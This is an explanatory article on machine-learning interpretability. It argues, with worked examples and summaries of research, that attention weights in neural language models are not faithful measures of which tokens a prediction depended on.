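# Why attention weights are not faithful measures of importance

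## What attention weights are and what it means to call them faithful

Attention is a method neural networks use to combine information from different parts of their input. A network that processes text splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers. An attention head, the unit that carries out the method, computes a weight for each token, multiplies each token's vector by its weight, and adds up the results. The weights are never negative and sum to one. Nearly all current language models rely on attention, and even a small one may contain several hundred heads.

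A head gives each token a single weight, so a program can easily colour a text by its weights, and readers tend to assume the darkest words decided the prediction. Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether that assumption is right. The argument is partly about what the weights do inside the network and partly about words like "important" and "explanation", which need more exact definitions than they have in everyday use.

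### From scores to a weighted sum

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and the form of attention they use. The network multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To collect information at one position, an attention head compares that position's query with the key of every token. This comparison determines how much of each token's value vector the head takes.

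The comparison is a dot product: multiply two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The head divides each dot product by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key, because very large dot products would push the next step into a region where training barely moves the numbers. This gives one score per token. The next step, the softmax, raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns any set of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the products. For a query q, keys k and values v, the weight α on token j and the head's output o are

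$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

Suppose an attention head processes the four-token review "a truly dull film", with the query (2, 1, 0, 1) and the key (2, 1, 3, 1) for "dull". Their dot product is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 6. The head divides this by 2, the square root of the number of entries in each key, so "dull" scores 3. Suppose also that the other tokens score 0, 1 and 1, and that each value vector has two entries.

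| Token | Score | e to the score | Weight α | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1.0 | 0.04 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| truly | 1 | 2.7 | 0.10 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.10) |
| dull | 3 | 20.1 | 0.76 | (−3, 1) | (−2.28, 0.76) |
| film | 1 | 2.7 | 0.10 | (1, 2) | (0.10, 0.20) |
| Total | | 26.5 | 1.00 | | (−2.18, 1.06) |

If the last layer uses only the first entry of the total, −2.18, and applies the standard logistic function to it, the model gives the review a probability of about 0.10 of being positive and classifies it as negative. A map of the weights shows "dull" in dark ink and the other words in faint ink.

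The weights in an attention map are relative. Adding 5 to every score would leave every weight unchanged, and deleting a token increases the weights of the others. The softmax also magnifies differences between scores, so a token that scores 2 points higher than another gets e², or about 7.4, times the weight.

### One attention layer or hundreds of heads

The models at the centre of the 2019 debate were simpler than a transformer. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mostly studied classifiers with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent encoder. A recurrent network processes a text one token at a time and carries a running summary, its hidden state, from each token to the next. Their encoder was a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes the text once forwards and once backwards and joins the two hidden states at each position. The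 attention layer scores each joined state, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and takes the weighted average of the states, which therefore also serve as the value vectors.

These models usually compute the scores with a small separate network, $e_i = u^\top \tanh(W_h h_i + W_q q)$, where $h_i$ is the state at position $i$, $q$ is the query, and $u$, $W_h$ and $W_q$ are learned. A film review has no accompanying question to supply $q$. Bastings and Filippova (2020) explain in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that $q$ is then either learned too or left out.

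For a film review of 179 tokens, the average length in a widely used IMDb collection, such a model produces 179 weights, one for each token, so the map is easy to draw. But the weight at position 40 multiplies the state at position 40, which already contains information from the words before and after it.

A transformer has no recurrence, but it mixes information between tokens many times. The encoder used by Vaswani and colleagues has 6 layers of 8 heads, and every position in the text has its own query in every head. Later models are larger. LLaMA-3.2-3B, one of the language models examined in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), has 28 layers of 24 heads, or 672 heads in all. Each token in this model can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so a text of 100 tokens produces 5,050 weights per head and about 3.4 million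 in total. Anyone who wants to colour each word by a single value must pick a head or average over many, and the network does not determine which choice to make.

An attention weight also reflects one point in the computation, and after the first layer, the vectors at that point may already contain information from other tokens. This is one of the main objections that Bastings and Filippova raise against attention maps. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why language models use a word after being told to avoid it, describes attention weights as a routing signal and warns against treating them as direct evidence that the model used the information. In the study's hardest cases, the forbidden word received an average weight of 0.011 when the model used it and 0.012 when the model avoided it.

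### How people came to read the weights as importance

The practice of reading attention weights as measures of importance began in machine translation. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, added attention to a recurrent translator so that it would not have to encode a whole sentence in one fixed-length vector. For each French word the model produced, they plotted the weights over the English source as a row of grey squares. When the model translated "European Economic Area", the weights skipped ahead to "Area" for the French "zone" and then moved back one word at a time. They wrote that such plots show which source positions "were considered more important when generating the target word".

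This was a fair reading for translation, and a bilingual reader could check it, since it is clear which English word "zone" translates. But it blurs the difference between a word and the encoder's state at that word's position. Earlier in the paper, Bahdanau and colleagues tie importance to this state, which they call the annotation, and explain that it summarises the words on both sides as well as the word itself. When they describe the plots, they treat a weight on the state as a weight on the word.

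Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, called attention an important way to explain neural models, at least for tasks such as translation and summarisation, where the output lines up with the input. Three years later, Jain and Wallace quoted the remark as the common view of the field but left out that qualification. Many researchers had also ignored it in practice. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that the transformer might also make models more interpretable, and observed that many of its attention heads seemed to follow the grammar of the sentence.

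Medical researchers took up the idea early, because doctors want reasons along with predictions. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, predicted heart failure from the health records of about 264,000 patients. They found the visits that contributed to a prediction by looking for the largest attention weights, which they considered straightforward. To find which diagnosis or drug within a visit mattered, they used a fuller calculation, multiplying the visit's weight by a second set of weights, by the learned vector for that diagnosis or drug, and by the parameters of the output layer. Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, assigned diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries and used attention to extract the snippet of text behind each code.

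*A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) still describes the weights as a direct indication of what a model finds most important. It suggests auditing models by checking whether the weights fall on the wrong parts of the data, which would mean something is wrong with the model. But it also urges researchers to be extremely careful about drawing conclusions from attention patterns. Jain and Wallace had already spelled out the underlying assumption that words with high weights are responsible for the output. They illustrate it with a scathing film review shaded by attention weight, in which the darkest word is "waste".

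### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. For attention weights, which give each token a number, faithfulness has a narrower meaning: the numbers should reflect what the prediction depended on.

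An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator trained on explanations written by people. It will produce the kind of explanation people write, but nothing ensures that this matches the model's computation. Mullenbach and colleagues provided evidence of this gap, apparently unintentionally. They showed a physician snippets for 100 predicted codes and asked him which ones adequately explained the code. He accepted 46 of the snippets selected by attention and 48 of those selected by a method that finds the text most similar to the code's official description, without using the model. The similarity method had some advantage because the researchers left out cases where it found no match, and attention led by 22 to 20 on snippets the physician marked as highly informative. Still, because a method that doesn't use the model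 scored about as well as attention, the ratings cannot be measuring faithfulness.

An explanation can also be faithful but unhelpful or unconvincing, though this case is less familiar. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, remark that a simple model is its own best explanation because it represents itself perfectly and people can understand it. A complex model also represents itself perfectly, but nobody can understand it. According to *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021), one version of the medical coding model has over six million learned parameters. A printout of them would be entirely faithful but useless to a doctor. A faithful explanation can also look wrong. Suppose a classifier has learned to call any review with an exclamation mark positive. A faithful map of its prediction would highlight the exclamation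 mark instead of the word "wonderful", and many people would conclude that the map was broken.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that tests of an explanation's faithfulness should not take people's opinions of it into account. People who understood the model well enough to assess faithfulness would not need the explanation. Showing that an explanation helps users make better decisions doesn't prove it is faithful either. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users will learn to trust the predictions that come with highlighted content words, and their decisions will improve, although the highlights are unrelated to the model's reasons. The danger is greatest when those reasons matter, as when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a convincing explanation for the model's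 actual reasons.

Measurements suggest that the two properties are at most weakly related. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared how closely the highlighted tokens matched human annotators' choices with how well those tokens preserved the model's prediction. Across three language models, the correlations were all smaller than 0.04. With about 400 examples per model, the study could have missed a weak relationship, though probably not a correlation of 0.14 or more.

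Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so it will fail on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg think it is more useful to establish how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

### Attention as a self-report

People treat an attention map as a kind of self-report, because they read numbers the model produces as a statement of the model's reasons. "Self-report" doesn't imply intent here, just as a fuel gauge reports how much fuel is in the tank without intending to.

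An attention weight of 0.76 on "dull" means that the head multiplied the corresponding vector by 0.76. This is true by definition, since the weight is the number used in the multiplication. People usually also take the weight to mean that the prediction depended mostly on "dull". Confirming that requires a separate measurement of the dependence, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg treat heat maps as claims for researchers to stress-test.

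Attention weights are faithful when their usual reading, that a higher weight means a more important token, agrees with the measured effects of interventions such as deleting tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a precise definition, in which a set of importance scores is faithful relative to a particular model, a family of interventions and a tolerance. The scores must predict the observed effects of the interventions to within the tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for interventions of that kind. Otherwise the experiment may be measuring how the model reacts to strange input, which may differ from how it works on ordinary text.

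Researchers can run the same kind of test on a model's self-reports in words. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) asks a model which word drove its answer, such as "hate" in a sentence about waking up early, and compares the reply with a word separately identified as influential. The study then trains models on the correct replies. Ordinary training doesn't directly teach attention weights to match the influential words, because it rewards only good predictions.

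### Importance needs a measure

All of this presupposes some way of finding out what a prediction depended on. Several exist, and they are not interchangeable.

The simplest measure of a token's importance is leave-one-out, the change in the model's output when that token is deleted. If f(x) is the output on a text x, and x₋ᵢ is the text without token i, the importance of i is f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ). Li and colleagues used this method, which they called erasure, to study sentiment classifiers, measuring the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some of their scores were negative. For example, the model did better on the positive review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" when the word "skip" was removed. Attention weights cannot show this kind of effect because they are never negative.

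Gradient importance measures how fast the output changes when a token's input vector changes by a tiny amount. It is the size of the derivative $\nabla_{x_i} f(x)$, and computing it takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network, whereas leave-one-out needs a new run for every token. Bastings and Filippova call this quantity sensitivity and distinguish it from saliency, the token's actual effect on the output. Multiplying the gradient by the input vector can estimate saliency.

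Shapley importance comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the members. Start from an empty text, add the tokens one at a time in some order, and note how much the output changes when token i arrives. The Shapley value φ is the average of that change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

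Here N is the set of all n tokens, and f(S) is the output when only the tokens in S are present. Lundberg and Lee showed that among methods whose scores add up, this is the only one that meets three conditions. The scores plus a baseline must equal the model's output. A missing feature must score zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, its score must not fall. Computing the scores exactly requires the output for every subset of tokens, and a review of 179 tokens has more than 10⁵³ subsets, so in practice programs work from a sample.

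These measures can disagree even in a very small model. Changing one word of the earlier review gives "a dull boring film", and we assume that "dull" or "boring" alone suffices for a negative verdict. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) used a two-input network with this property to show how removal and gradients can both fail, a problem they call saturation. An attention head can implement the same rule. In our example, "dull" and "boring" each have a value of 1, while "a" and "film" have a value of 0. The scores are 10 for "dull", 5 for "boring" and 0 for the other words. The softmax gives "dull" a weight of 0.993 and "boring" 0.007, so the weighted sum c is almost exactly 1. The output is 2c, capped at 1, where 1 means negative.

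If "dull" is deleted, the softmax redistributes the weight, so "boring" rises from 0.007 to 0.987 and the output stays at 1. Deleting "boring" instead also leaves the output at 1. Each word therefore has a leave-one-out importance of zero, although deleting both lowers the output to 0. The gradient is also zero, because 2c is far above the ceiling and tiny changes don't affect the output. In the Shapley calculation, whichever of the two words is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each word comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a value of one half.

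| Measure | a | dull | boring | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Value set to zero, weights kept | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

The attention weights match none of the three standard measures, and they could not, because "dull" and "boring" are interchangeable for this model. Swapping their scores, so that "boring" gets 0.993 instead of "dull", leaves the output unchanged for every possible selection of the four words. Any measure that depends only on which words are present and what the model outputs must therefore give the two words equal importance, which the attention weights do not.

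The weights are faithful by the measure in the last row of the table. Setting the value of "dull" to zero inside the network, while keeping the original weights, reduces the output from 1 to about 0.01. Doing the same to "boring" does not change the output. This measures the route that the information took on one particular run. One objection is that the head would never have computed those weights if "dull" had been absent.

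Some of the disagreement over attention is about what counts as an explanation. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019), the best-known reply to Jain and Wallace, argues that whether attention explains a prediction depends on one's definition of explanation, and that attention scores can offer an explanation without being the only one. For example, saying that the verdict came through "dull" accurately describes this run, but it misleads a reader who wants to know whether the verdict would have been the same without the word.

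Shapley values also fail to distinguish some cases. They give each word one half whether the model needs both words to reach its verdict or each word supplies half of the output. Leave-one-out distinguishes these cases, giving each word 1 in the first and one half in the second. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, one assumption behind all heat maps is that different parts of the input contribute independently. Two words that can substitute for each other violate this assumption.

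An experimenter who tests faithfulness by removing words must decide what, if anything, to put in their place. Deleting words leaves broken text, while replacing them with words from other examples keeps the length but may introduce misleading content. Basu and Chakraborty tried both methods. They kept the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest attention weights, deleted or replaced the rest, and checked how often this preserved the prediction better than keeping a random set of the same size. On a task of judging how one sentence relates to another, the high-attention tokens of the model Llama-3.2 beat the random sets 86.4 per cent of the time under deletion but only 42.6 per cent under replacement, which is worse than chance. Across 28 combinations of model and dataset, changing the method moved 5 results across the researchers' threshold for positive evidence. For the model Qwen on the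 same sentence task, the figures were 77.3 and 77.5 per cent. Such agreement is better evidence of faithfulness than a high score under only one method.

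## What training rewards and what it leaves unchecked

Ordinary training never compares a model's attention weights with leave-one-out scores or any other measure of importance. If the two end up matching, something else in training must have brought them together. The argument that nothing guarantees a match has three premises:

1. The loss, which is the number that training reduces, scores only the model's predictions.
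2. Training changes the attention weights only in ways that tend to lower the loss.
3. Many different settings of the weights reach the same loss.

Training can therefore stop at weights that reflect importance or at weights that do not, because the loss is the same for both. The weights may still reflect importance, and in some simple models they provably do. Each premise also faces a serious objection, which is easier to state after working out how training changes a weight.

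### The gradient on a score

Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how a small change in each of the model's parameters would affect the loss, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In a classifier, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label.

The softmax turns scores into attention weights $\alpha_i$, so we need to know how the loss L changes with a score. Let $s_i$ be the score of token i, c the head's weighted sum of value vectors $\sum_j \alpha_j v_j$, and g the gradient ∂L/∂c, which is the direction in which moving c raises the loss fastest. A value vector $v_i$ helps the current prediction if $g \cdot v_i$ is negative and hurts it if $g \cdot v_i$ is positive.

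Increasing one weight on its own would add more of that token's vector to c, so $\partial L/\partial \alpha_j = g \cdot v_j$. But the weights must sum to one. Raising $s_i$ increases $\alpha_i$ at the rate $\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)$ and lowers every other weight $\alpha_j$ at the rate $\alpha_i \alpha_j$. Adding up these effects gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = \alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)\,g \cdot v_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_i \alpha_j\, g \cdot v_j = \alpha_i\, g \cdot (v_i - c)$$

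Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) derive the same formula in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) also derives it, and notes that it has the form of a reinforcement learning rule in which a program makes an action more likely if it does better than the program's current average.

Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their dot products with g are −1, 0 and 1. The weighted average g·c is then −0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = −0.3. The last column shows the weights after one step of size 1, as if training adjusted the scores directly.

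| Token | Weight α | g·v | g·(v − c) | Gradient on the score | Weight after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.35 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Third | 0.2 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so the first token's score rises and the other two fall. The second token loses weight even though its vector does no harm, because the average is better than zero. If the weights were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 with the same dot products, the average would be +0.3 and the second token would gain weight. A token's score therefore rises when its vector is better than the current average, so the same vector can raise a token's score in one text and lower it in another.

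The gradient also scales with α, the factor at the front of the formula. If the first token had a weight of 0.001 and the average stayed at −0.3, its gradient would be −0.0007 instead of −0.35. A useful token that starts with almost no weight therefore gains weight very slowly.

This calculation also gives the best objection to the premise that the loss scores only predictions, because it shows that training computes something very close to an erasure test for every token at every step. If we drop token i from the sum and let the softmax share its weight among the others, the sum moves by $\alpha_i(c - v_i)/(1-\alpha_i)$. To a first approximation, the loss therefore changes by the gradient on $s_i$ divided by $-(1-\alpha_i)$. In the example, dropping the first token would raise the loss by 0.35/0.5 = 0.70, while dropping the second or third would lower it by about 0.13 or 0.33.

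But training uses this estimate of a token's effect only to adjust the attention score slightly. The resulting weight reflects many such adjustments, most of them computed on other texts and with earlier versions of the model, and no step compares the weight with the token's estimated effect. By the time the loss stops falling, the adjustments have mostly shrunk or cancelled out, and the weights stay where they are. The estimate also applies to the vector at a position, which may contain information from other words.

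### Scores that change as a side effect

Training cannot adjust each attention weight independently, because one set of parameters produces the weights for every text, and often the value vectors too. A change to those parameters that helps in one place has effects elsewhere, so a weight can change even when its own change does not lower the loss.

Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, worked out these effects for a small classifier with no encoder. Each word has a learned vector e, which is also its value vector. The word's attention score is e·q/λ, where q is a learned query and λ is a fixed scaling factor, like the √d_k in a transformer. The word's polarity score is e·w, where w is the output layer's weight vector. This score determines how far the word pushes the prediction towards positive or negative. The model's output is the attention-weighted average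 of the polarity scores.

For the analysis, Sun and Lu assume balanced data in which every word occurs only in positive texts, only in negative texts, or evenly in both. Near the end of training, positive words gain positive polarity and negative words gain negative polarity, while neutral words stay near zero. The formula above gives part of the change in a word's attention score. This part favours positive and negative words over neutral ones, as readers of attention maps would hope.

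Another part has nothing to do with whether the word should get more weight. When training raises a word's polarity, it moves the vector e in the direction of w, which also changes e·q unless q and w are perpendicular. The sign of q·w determines whether positive words gain attention and negative words lose it, or the reverse. This side effect becomes relatively stronger as λ grows.

Sun and Lu tested the analysis on four collections of texts. With λ set to 10, positive and negative words generally had higher attention scores than neutral ones. With λ at 100, positive words had lower attention scores than neutral ones on a collection of short film reviews. Yet the model's accuracy hardly changed, from 82.2 per cent with λ at 10 to 81.2 with λ at 100. The polarity scores were large enough to determine the prediction even though the attention weights were nearly equal. On the longer IMDB reviews,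 accuracy was 89.2 per cent with λ at 10 and 89.3 with λ at 10,000.

They also added a term to the loss that pushes q·w towards zero. This made the attention scores easier to interpret but did not significantly improve accuracy. So the premise is not strictly true, since weights also change for reasons unrelated to their own usefulness. This strengthens the conclusion, because such changes are another way that weights can differ from importance.

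### Reaching the same loss with different weights

Different attention weights can produce the same loss. In the earlier example, the review "a truly dull film", "dull" had a weight of 0.76 and a value of −3 in the entry that decided the prediction, and the weighted sum was −2.18. If all four tokens had a weight of 0.25 and the value of "dull" were −9.72, the sum would still be −2.18. The prediction and the loss would be the same, but the attention map would be uniformly grey.

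Training can reach either solution because it adjusts the value vectors along with the scores. The gradient on a value vector is $\partial L/\partial v_i = \alpha_i g$, summed over all the queries that attend to the token. Agarwal and colleagues describe a resulting feedback loop in which the value vector of a token with more weight improves faster, which makes the token more useful and raises its weight further. They also observe that attention often settles early in training while the value vectors keep changing. If so, the final attention map may still reflect what suited the value vectors much earlier in training.

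Training changes the weights little or not at all under two conditions. The first is that the value vectors are all alike, as they would be if the encoder copied the same summary into every position. Then v − c is zero for every token, and any set of weights works as well as any other. The second is that the loss is low, which brings the gradient close to zero. In the "dull" example, the model assigns the wrong label a probability of 0.10, and the gradient on the score of "dull" is about −0.06. If the value of "dull" went from −3 to −10 with the weights unchanged, the probability of the wrong label would fall to about 0.0006 and the gradient would shrink to about −0.001. The weights would then barely move, even if they were a poor guide to importance.

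One could object that changing the value vectors cannot always make up for poor weights. A value of −9.72 works for a review of four words, but in a review of 400 words, equal weights would multiply it by only 0.0025. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) prove a theorem to this effect in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*. Their model must output +1 if a string of any length contains a particular symbol and −1 if it doesn't. In their solution, all the attention goes to the target symbol, which has a value of 2, and the model then subtracts 1. With equal weights, a single occurrence in a string of 100 symbols would produce 2/100 − 1 = −0.98, almost the same output as if the symbol were absent.

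Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that for any fixed attention there is some target symbol for which no choice of output weights brings the error close to zero. Training only the attention also fails. Training succeeds with one step on the output layer, then one step on the attention, and then further training of the output layer. It fails if the attention step comes first. The gradient formula suggests that the order matters because the scores respond to differences between value vectors, and those differences contain no information about the target before the output layer has learned anything.

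So the premise fails for a single head on this task, because a low loss does constrain the attention weights. It holds again with more heads. If there are as many heads as symbols, and each head is permanently fixed on a different symbol, training the output layer alone is enough to reach a low loss. The attention weights would then be the same whichever symbol the model had to find.

Gradient descent may also favour some solutions over others with the same loss. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) studied this in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, using a model with only trainable value vectors and a softmax. The model can produce the required output with equal weights or with all the weight on a single vector. They prove that when training with the logistic loss starts from equal weights and random vectors, it always drifts towards putting all the weight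 on a single vector.

This preference makes maps sharp and convincing, but not informative. The vector that happens to align best with the target direction at the random start stays the best aligned throughout training and ends up with nearly all the weight. The model has no input text, so no position contains more information than another. A full transformer differs because it computes all its value vectors with one shared matrix, so training cannot move them independently. Still, the result shows that nearly all the weight can settle on one position by chance, which is one reason to expect maps to vary between training runs.

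### Weights that encode the label

In all these cases the weights only set the proportions in which value vectors are mixed. But the pattern of weights can also carry information. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) give an extreme example in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*. An attention layer could put its weight on the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one, whatever those words were. The later layers could then classify the text from the position of the weight alone. The predictions would be accurate, but the attention map would be useless for finding the words that made a text positive or negative. Bai and colleagues call this a combinatorial shortcut.

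They tested whether training produces such shortcuts by building a classifier for IMDB reviews. It computed its query from the whole review but could attend only to the first five words and four extra tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D". These tokens appeared in every review, so their presence gave no information about the label, but they still received most of the attention when the next layer just added up the weighted vectors.

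| Reviews | Weight on "A" | Weight on "B", "C" and "D" | Total on the four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 68.0% | 0.3% | 68.3% |
| Negative | 0.1% | 93.4% | 93.5% |

The attention layer had in effect already classified the review and encoded the answer in which letter it weighted. Bai and colleagues suspect that the letters took on these roles because the fixed word vectors place "A" slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", and the other three slightly closer to "bad". With a more complex network after the attention layer, the four tokens received 17.0 per cent of the weight in positive reviews and 85.2 per cent in negative ones.

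Such a map correctly shows that most of what reached the classifier in a positive review came from "A", but not how other words, through the query, supplied the evidence that the review was positive.

The design encouraged the shortcut, because the query contained information about the whole review and the permitted words usually did not. Another experiment in the study used only the words of the reviews. Bai and colleagues took an existing method that trains a selector to pick the ten words that best explain another model's output, and they added that output to the selector's input. When they gave the other model only the chosen words, it reproduced its original output for 48.8 per cent of the reviews, compared with 89.2 per cent before the change. The selector often picked words such as "and", apparently because its choice of words was already enough to convey the output to the later layers.

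Bai and colleagues compare the problem to a badly designed medical study. If only unusually strong people become miners, comparing miners with everyone else will hide the harm of mining. Similarly, the later layers receive each text only with the weights that the attention layer assigned to it, so they never learn what a word predicts under other weights. When the researchers first trained the later layers with random attention weights, then froze those layers and trained the attention layer, the four letters' share fell to 6.9 per cent in positive reviews and 20.6 per cent in negative ones. This supports their diagnosis that the shortcut develops when both parts of the network train together.

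### Why weights often follow importance anyway

Still, attention in ordinary text classifiers often falls on sensible words. *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (Snell, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) explains this by the order in which a model learns. Early in training, the attention weights are nearly equal, and the model learns which words tend to occur with which labels. The value vectors of those words become more useful than average, so their attention weights then increase.

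To test this, they trained classifiers with the attention weights frozen at equal values, ranked the positions by how well each alone would predict the correct label, and compared the rankings with the attention of normally trained models. In 53 per cent of IMDB reviews, the most attended position was in the top 5 per cent of the frozen model's ranking, against about 5 per cent by chance. For the short film reviews, the figure was 20 per cent, against 8 per cent by chance. The word with the greatest gradient importance was in the top group for 62 per cent of the IMDB reviews and 22 per cent of the short film reviews.

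On this account, attention weights and gradient importance agree because both follow the associations between words and labels. Snell and colleagues note that the training objective "does not explicitly reward this". The agreement should therefore weaken where such associations are missing. In one of their tests, a model had to copy sequences that always contained the same 40 words in different orders, so no input word was associated with any particular output word. Training sometimes failed to produce working attention. Training succeeded every time when each sequence instead contained 40 words drawn from a set of 60.

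Snell and colleagues also show that the best weights need not favour the position that is most predictive on its own. Suppose a model chooses between three output words, and the first is correct. One position supports all three words equally, so alone it gives the correct word a probability of one third. A second position strongly supports the third word and counts strongly against the second word, and a third position does the opposite. Either of these alone gives the correct word a probability of less than 0.01. The best weights are nevertheless one half for each of these two positions and zero for the neutral one, because the two errors then cancel and the probability rises to 0.86. Snell and colleagues consider such cases rare in real data.

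Two theorems from 2025 show that training leads attention to the informative tokens, and they are the strongest objection to this report's argument. The one by Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, applies to a classifier with one attention layer and a fixed output vector. A single training step moves each token's vector along the output vector, in proportion to how much more often the token occurs in positive texts than in negative ones. The token vectors are then frozen and only the query is trained. As training continues, the query grows without limit. If its direction settles, the informative token has the highest attention score in every text, though irrelevant tokens may tie with it unless the data meet a further condition.

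In this setting the map would be faithful, because nearly all the weight falls on the only token that could have decided the prediction. But the proof assumes that every text contains exactly one token that occurs only with its label, and that every other token occurs equally often with both labels. It also requires extremely long vectors, with a stated bound of more than 10⁴⁴ entries per vector even for two texts of two tokens each. Bounds in such proofs are often much larger than necessary, and Wu and colleagues found similar patterns in models of ordinary size trained on IMDB and Yelp reviews, including one with two layers. Before training, however, they removed punctuation, very common words and rare tokens, which real models also have to distribute attention over.

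Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, study a harder problem. Every token is random noise, but in positive examples a few tokens in unpredictable places also contain a weak signal. A classifier that averages all L tokens equally needs a signal strength proportional to √L. With the right query, attention needs only slightly more than √(2 log L). For 10,000 tokens, √L is 100 and √(2 log L) is about 4.3. Good weights therefore make much weaker signals detectable, and the loss again depends strongly on them.

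Barnfield and colleagues start with the query and output weights at zero. The first training step leaves the query unchanged, because g is zero when the output weights are zero. The second step aligns the query with the signal, almost perfectly if there are enough examples. But the sign of the alignment depends on the learning rates, the share of positive examples and the strength of the signal. With some settings the sign is negative, and attention favours the tokens without the signal. The researchers give a formula for settings that avoid this. Even in this model, then, the result depends on choices unrelated to which tokens are informative.

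Several assumptions behind these theorems fail in deep models. Ordinary sentences contain negation and repetition, so their meaning rarely depends on one independent token. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only how often tokens occur with each label, not how tokens affect one another. Real labels also contain mistakes. *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism* (2024) proves that attention can fit mislabelled examples and still learn the relevant signal, provided the signal is strong enough relative to the noise. In its experiment on news articles, however, mislabelled examples reduced accuracy on new texts. Both theorems also assume that different parts of the model are trained in separate stages, whereas the layers of real models are trained together. According to *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026), nearly all theory of this kind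 covers a single layer, and the only two earlier multi-layer studies it identifies train the layers one at a time.

Perhaps the most important assumption is that each vector contains information only about its own token. Snell and colleagues tested a case where it fails, using 40-word sequences labeled positive if they contained a particular keyword. They gave the classifier a recurrent encoder and kept the attention weights equal. Early in training, the vector at the keyword's position was the most predictive. After long training, the vector at the last position was by far the most predictive, and the one at the keyword's position was no better than average. Ordinary training may not go this far, since attention usually stops being equal well before then. But an attention layer that selected the most informative vector in this model would put its weight on the last position, and the attention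 map would highlight whatever word was there.

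## Why a large weight can make a small contribution

Even when a head learns to put most of its weight on a sensible word, that word may contribute little to the output. The head multiplies each weight by a value vector, which an attention map leaves out. A heavily weighted vector may be very short, may make the prediction less likely, or may consist mostly of information from other words. In a long text, very different weights can also produce exactly the same output, which makes it harder to treat any one set of weights as the reason for that output.

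### Short vectors and long ones

After a transformer head adds up its weighted value vectors, the layer multiplies the total by an output matrix. Transforming each vector first and adding them up afterwards gives the same result. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, use this to write the output y as a sum with one term per token:

$$y = \sum_j \alpha_j f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

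Here $x_j$ is the vector that enters the layer at position j, and $W^V$, $b^V$ and $W^O$ are learned. The transformed vector $f(x_j)$ is what the head would output if all its weight fell on token j. The size of the token's contribution is its weight times the length of this vector. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08. A token with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 5 contributes 1.0, which is 12.5 times as much, although an attention map would show it as a quarter as important.

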